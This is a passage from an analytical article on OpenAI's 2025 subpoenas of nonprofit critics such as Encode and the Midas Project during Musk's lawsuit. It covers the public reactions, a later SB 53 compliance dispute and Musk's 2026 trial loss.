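The rebuke Calvin mentioned in his thread came in a late August 2025 ruling about Musk's bid, but thezvi cited it against Kwon as if it covered the questions to Encode.

OpenAI had asked Meta for its documents on any bid for OpenAI. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI. According to NDTV, Musk's lawyers objected to OpenAI's "expansive discovery" and told the court that OpenAI already had documents from both. OpenAI's lawyers answered that their requests were targeted and that they needed Meta's help because many of the conversations had allegedly been oral, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents*.

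The magistrate judge sided with Musk and Meta for the time being. Koenig reported that discovery about the offer and any part Meta played in it would have to wait. The court had earlier let OpenAI look into Musk's attempts to acquire the company and his past plans for it. Field reported that the court was now reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

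The judge criticised OpenAI for taking a limited permission too far. The judge referred to "potential discovery" as well as what OpenAI had already sought, and might have had other subpoenas in mind. The quoted words don't mention Encode, SB 53 or intimidation. Still, the ruling weakens Kwon's claim that OpenAI was simply following normal procedure in this case. It may also help explain why the company let Encode's objection stand, since the bid was central to the counterclaims that made Musk's links to Encode relevant.

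### The deputy's visit

Kwon's explanation of the deputy is more convincing. He wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. That would explain the strange phone calls, although Calvin evidently didn't realise what they were about.

Personal service was common in this lawsuit. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025), published the day Calvin posted his thread, reported that process servers and investigators working for Musk's side had tried 11 times to reach a former interim chief executive of OpenAI. The judge eventually let them serve the subpoena by FedEx.

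OpenAI's lawyers could have taken the gentler step of asking Encode's lawyers, whose names and email addresses were on the first page of the amicus brief, to accept the papers. Kwon doesn't say whether anyone asked them to.

### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

"We did not oppose SB53," Kwon wrote. "We provided comments for harmonization with other standards." This seems true in the formal sense. The opponents legislative staff recorded were business groups, and Lehane's letter to Newsom never named the bill.

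Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose the bill is misleading in substance, given the exemption Lehane had asked for. As evidence of good faith, Kwon said OpenAI was among the first to sign the EU code and one of the few companies testing its models with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Those commitments are to its credit, but the EU code or an agreement with CAISI would also have qualified OpenAI for the exemption. Field wrote that OpenAI had "publicly fought the legislation", which is too strong for a letter that proposed an alternative route to compliance. It would be fairer to say OpenAI tried to weaken the bill without formally opposing it.

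Kwon also said the subpoena was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53", but in the same post he wrote that OpenAI had been asking who was funding Encode's efforts "connected to both this lawsuit and SB53". By his own account, then, the company wanted to use the Musk case to learn about Encode's work on the bill.

### Scorched earth or poor supervision

Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI and technology law, saw "something poetic" in OpenAI using "scorched-earth legal tactics" against nonprofits so it could stop being one itself. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called that description "extremely hyperbolic". Lee answered that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had "never heard of a company behaving like this".

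Ngo has a point about the phrase. OpenAI didn't sue Encode, and it seems to have dropped the matter after Encode objected. Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's litigation against nonprofits that had criticised X, but a lawsuit is much more destructive than a subpoena. Lee's 20 years of reporting are still decent evidence that the requests were unusual. Grimmelmann also thought an approach suited to a fight between giant companies was "really oppressive" when aimed at small nonprofits, and said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

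Lee also suggested that OpenAI's leaders might never have decided to harass anyone. The company might have hired lawyers who "use scorched-earth tactics all the time" and failed to supervise them. He wasn't sure this was better than deliberate harassment, because a company that hires a "bulldog lawyer" is responsible for the harm that lawyer does.

The rest of the case lends this some support. In July 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers scolded both sides and threw out 16 of OpenAI's defences in a two-page order, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). The August ruling shows that OpenAI's lawyers also overreached against Meta, where nobody could suspect them of trying to intimidate a small charity. Kwon had to check with the law firm about the deputy, which suggests that OpenAI's executives were not following the details of how the firm served the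 papers.

Poor supervision is a less convincing explanation for request 7. Someone had to know that Encode was working on SB 53 and decide to ask about it, so the question could not have come from a template. That person could have been a junior lawyer who had read Encode's website. But O'Leary defended the inquiries in September, and Kwon defended the full list in October after reading it closely enough to post it. Kwon might have been reluctant to disown the subpoena because admitting that it was excessive could have helped Encode seek its costs. But he could have stayed silent about request 7, and instead he said that OpenAI still wanted the answers.

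## The other subpoenaed groups, the reaction and events since

Within days of Calvin's thread, NBC News had counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, a figure later repeated by Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Besides Encode and FLI, they were:

- the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog that monitors AI companies
- Ekō, an online campaign group
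- the San Francisco Foundation, a community grantmaker
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI)

### What the groups had in common

All of them had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Michael Page, the former litigator who had disputed Kwon's defence, linked four of the groups to particular campaigns. The Midas Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how the company had changed, and had worked with Encode on the open letter asking for transparency. Encode and LASST had backed *Not For Private Gain*, the letter Page had also worked on, and Ekō had its own campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

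Musk's lawsuit explains the list much less well. Page wrote that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed amicus briefs in the case, so Kwon's point about outsiders who insert themselves into litigation did not apply to them. Kwon gave a broader reason in his second post. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations ran campaigns "backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure", and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

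A group could oppose OpenAI's restructuring without backing Musk. Page said that Encode, LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had all publicly criticised Musk. Musk could still have secretly funded them, but their criticism of him makes their position on the restructuring poor evidence that he did.

Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena to ask about the restructuring, and had told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI's lawyers could have checked this with a few requests about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, which the subpoena did include. But they also asked for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Bell called this a "fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy. That strategy was of obvious interest to OpenAI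 because the foundation was asking the attorney general to protect the charity's assets.

OpenAI had a better reason to question FLI, which had taken money from Musk in 2015 and published the 2023 letter he supported. It subpoenaed FLI's president, Max Tegmark, in August and the institute on 2 October. Kwon said on 10 October that discovery had closed, which left little time for the negotiation between lawyers that, by his account, normally narrows a broad request. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, called the subpoenas "quite broad".

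LASST's subpoena is the most revealing comparison with Calvin's. According to Field, OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for all its documents on two California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring, at least concerned the same subject as Musk's case, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, almost a year before OpenAI began serving these subpoenas.

OpenAI's lawyers had asked two groups about different bills, which makes it harder to dismiss the SB 53 request as one lawyer's mistake. Kwon pointed out that the Midas Project's subpoena did not mention SB 53, but tailoring the requests to each group's work would also explain that.

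As far as is known, OpenAI did not subpoena every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which released *The OpenAI Files* jointly with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena by 20 October. Page hadn't either, and joked that living in London had protected him.

### Tyler Johnston's subpoenas

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, was in California on the evening of 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. The man worked for a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for his organisation. Landymore's headline is misleading about this visit, because the man was a hired process server and Johnston wasn't home.

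On 12 August, a week before the visit, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's harassment counterclaims against Musk, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Those counterclaims were OpenAI's best justification for asking outsiders about him.

Kwon posted Johnston's subpoena on X as well. OpenAI asked about links to Musk and Meta, and also requested the Midas Project's complete funding history and all documents about OpenAI's governance, structure or possible changes to either. Another request covered potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Johnston wrote that answering would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Those categories are Johnston's own description, as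 with Calvin's account of his subpoena, but a demand for all documents on the subject would cover them.

Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. He also told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the Midas Project's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. If Musk was funding the group, Johnston said, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The filing was free to check and would have shown OpenAI's lawyers how small the organisation was, though it could not have ruled out a more recent donation.

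Kwon gave the Midas Project as his example of groups that were "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

Johnston founded his group in March 2024, nineteen months before October 2025 and just after Musk filed his first lawsuit. Kwon's chronology is technically right if he meant that suit, but the group is older than the federal case in which OpenAI subpoenaed it. The coincidence means little, because Johnston could hardly have founded the group to fight OpenAI's plan for a new structure when OpenAI did not publish its reasons for the plan until December 2024.

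### What the subpoenas cost

Field reported in October that Johnston had so far avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but had needed a lawyer to learn that he could. He also discussed the subpoenas with other recipients and found that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable. He wrote that if he had been "a bit more green", the subpoena might have worked.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that recipients would face large legal bills whether they searched their records to comply with the subpoena or went to court to cancel it. He did not mention the cheaper option Encode chose, a written objection, but that also requires a lawyer. Page called the effect "an effective tax on criticism of OAI", because groups that criticised the company could expect to pay for lawyers.

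After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore reports that Johnston blamed the news coverage for the refusals. Even an insurer that thought the Midas Project had done nothing wrong could decide that the premium wasn't worth the risk of covering a tiny organisation caught up in a fight between two very rich opponents. That judgement could stay the same even if OpenAI dropped its requests.

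Johnston's difficulty getting insurance is the most concrete harm anyone has described, though it rests on his own account. He looked for insurance only after the incident, so some insurers might have refused a one-man watchdog of powerful AI companies anyway. The refusal that cited the dispute is better evidence that the dispute caused harm. Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable was another way to constrain its speech. It could have that effect even if nobody at OpenAI had thought about insurance, since a group without cover has to worry more about being sued over what it publishes.

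The subpoenas could also scare off sources. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company, and the Midas Project held private information about people who had signed the open letter. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that current and former OpenAI employees had probably talked to Encode about SB 53 and would not want OpenAI reading their messages. A successful objection keeps those messages private, but an employee considering talking to such a group can't be sure that its next objection will succeed.

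Lawyers call this a chilling effect, when fear of the consequences discourages lawful speech. It is hard to measure because a source who decides not to call leaves no record. The groups kept talking. Calvin and Johnston became far better known because of the subpoenas, though Bell complained that the publicity had drawn attention away from the restructuring, telling Field that "[you] end up with a story about the subpoenas."

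### Reactions inside and outside OpenAI

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that some of the company's work was great, such as its research on monitoring models' written reasoning, but that the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work" were not. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that "almost nobody who works at OpenAI has a clue" about such tactics and thought the staff should know. If he is right, it is harder to see the subpoenas as something OpenAI's researchers wanted, but that doesn't excuse the executives who defended them.

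Criticism also came from outside the AI safety movement. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi describes as "no friend to AI safety advocates", told Kwon that the published requests did not support his account of them. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, worried about precedent. He argued that OpenAI would soon have fleets of AI agents able to do long legal tasks, so it had to show restraint now or court cases might become contests of computing power. That concern goes beyond this subpoena, which human lawyers could easily have written. But much of the burden in this affair arose because a broad demand takes less work to make than to answer, and cheap legal labour on one side would widen that gap.

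Hammond also found it amusing that anyone would suspect Musk of funding AI safety nonprofits, given how little his foundation gives away. He overlooked Musk's donation to FLI.

The most striking response came from Joshua Achiam, then still OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who prefaced his criticism by saying he was possibly risking his "whole career". He did not give his views on SB 53 but commended Calvin for speaking up. He said OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight Musk with and many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

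Achiam compared the episode to what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis, the 2024 dispute over non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, helped expose the practice, and OpenAI reversed it. Achiam called him "genuinely heroic". He concluded from the dispute that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs".

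In the 2024 contracts, OpenAI explicitly demanded silence and threatened a specific penalty, but it never told Calvin or Johnston to stop talking. Dropping those agreements left former employees freer to speak to groups like the Midas Project. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers demanded records that would have included those conversations. Johnston compared the two cases more harshly, writing that OpenAI had once tried to silence its own employees "with similar tactics" and was now doing it to charities.

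OpenAI also responded differently from how it had in 2024. Achiam said he had been reassured then because everyone recognised the mistake and corrected it. This time Kwon defended the company's conduct. Thezvi wrote that he would be about half as worried about the incident if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for overzealous lawyers. A commenter on the post, who thought Altman's earlier apologies had changed nothing, asked why an apology would make him less worried.

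Some people thought the outrage had gone too far, or gave OpenAI some credit. Richard Ngo objected to the phrase "scorched-earth". Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told OpenAI that it seemed to have "overreached" but thanked it for "using courts like a civilized institution", because outsiders can scrutinise a subpoena, unlike a covert investigation carried out with the company's own AI. In this case, though, the scrutiny came because Calvin went public and Kwon then released the text. Achiam agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and said he would not work at OpenAI if its commitment to doing good were not sincere. Thezvi defended the general norm that employees don't air a company's problems without permission, so he did not take Achiam's fear for his career as a mark against OpenAI.

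The affair soon became part of a wider argument about who was behind the safety movement. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, grouped Kwon's remarks with comments that week by David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser. Both men had suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. Safety groups told Zeff that the remarks were Silicon Valley's latest attempt to intimidate critics. There is no sign that Kwon and Sacks coordinated.

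### The restructuring and a complaint under SB 53

OpenAI completed its restructuring later that October. Johnston had speculated that the company wanted to bury its critics in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the change. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but also with a discovery deadline in the Musk case, and nobody has shown that the subpoenas affected either attorney general's decision.

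In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

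OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model with high cybersecurity capability could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute shows how much of SB 53 depends on wording that companies choose. OpenAI may have intended the meaning it claims, but a framework is a poor check on a company that can decide what ambiguous wording means after releasing a model. The accusation by Johnston's watchdog group does not establish that OpenAI broke the law, but it does show that the subpoena had not stopped the group from challenging OpenAI.

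### Musk's defeat and what became of OpenAI's suspicions

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the final decision was Judge Gonzalez Rogers's, and she accepted its verdict the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

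The jury considered only the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. It did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk cited this when he announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that the only question was when the two men had stolen the charity. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the date on which the deadline passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings.

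The verdict was a clear win for OpenAI, but it has little bearing on Encode's argument, because the directors' duty to the charity's mission didn't depend on when Musk noticed a problem.

The fate of OpenAI's counterclaims is less clear. The jury's answers in May concerned the timing of Musk's own claims. OpenAI's web page *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, still online in November 2026, lists the company's legal successes against him: the verdict, the dismissal of another federal case in California and a decision by Brazil's competition regulator. It doesn't list a win on the counterclaims, and OpenAI would presumably have included one. The page also says "the court has affirmed" the verdict, but that could refer to Gonzalez Rogers accepting it, so it is not good evidence that Musk has lost his appeal.

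On the same page OpenAI alleges that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign, and that he coordinated with Zuckerberg in repeated attempts to undermine the company. It does not mention Encode, the Midas Project or any of the other subpoenaed nonprofits. By then OpenAI had been through discovery and a trial, and it had good reason to publicise any proof that Musk was paying its critics. The omission doesn't prove the groups were independent of him, but it is what one would expect if OpenAI had found no such proof.

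OpenAI does not appear to have apologised to any of the groups or announced a change in how its lawyers deal with critics. In a later interview with the media outlet A More Perfect Union, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" for such a valuable company to have his address, and that he now expected the whole AI industry to use aggressive tactics.
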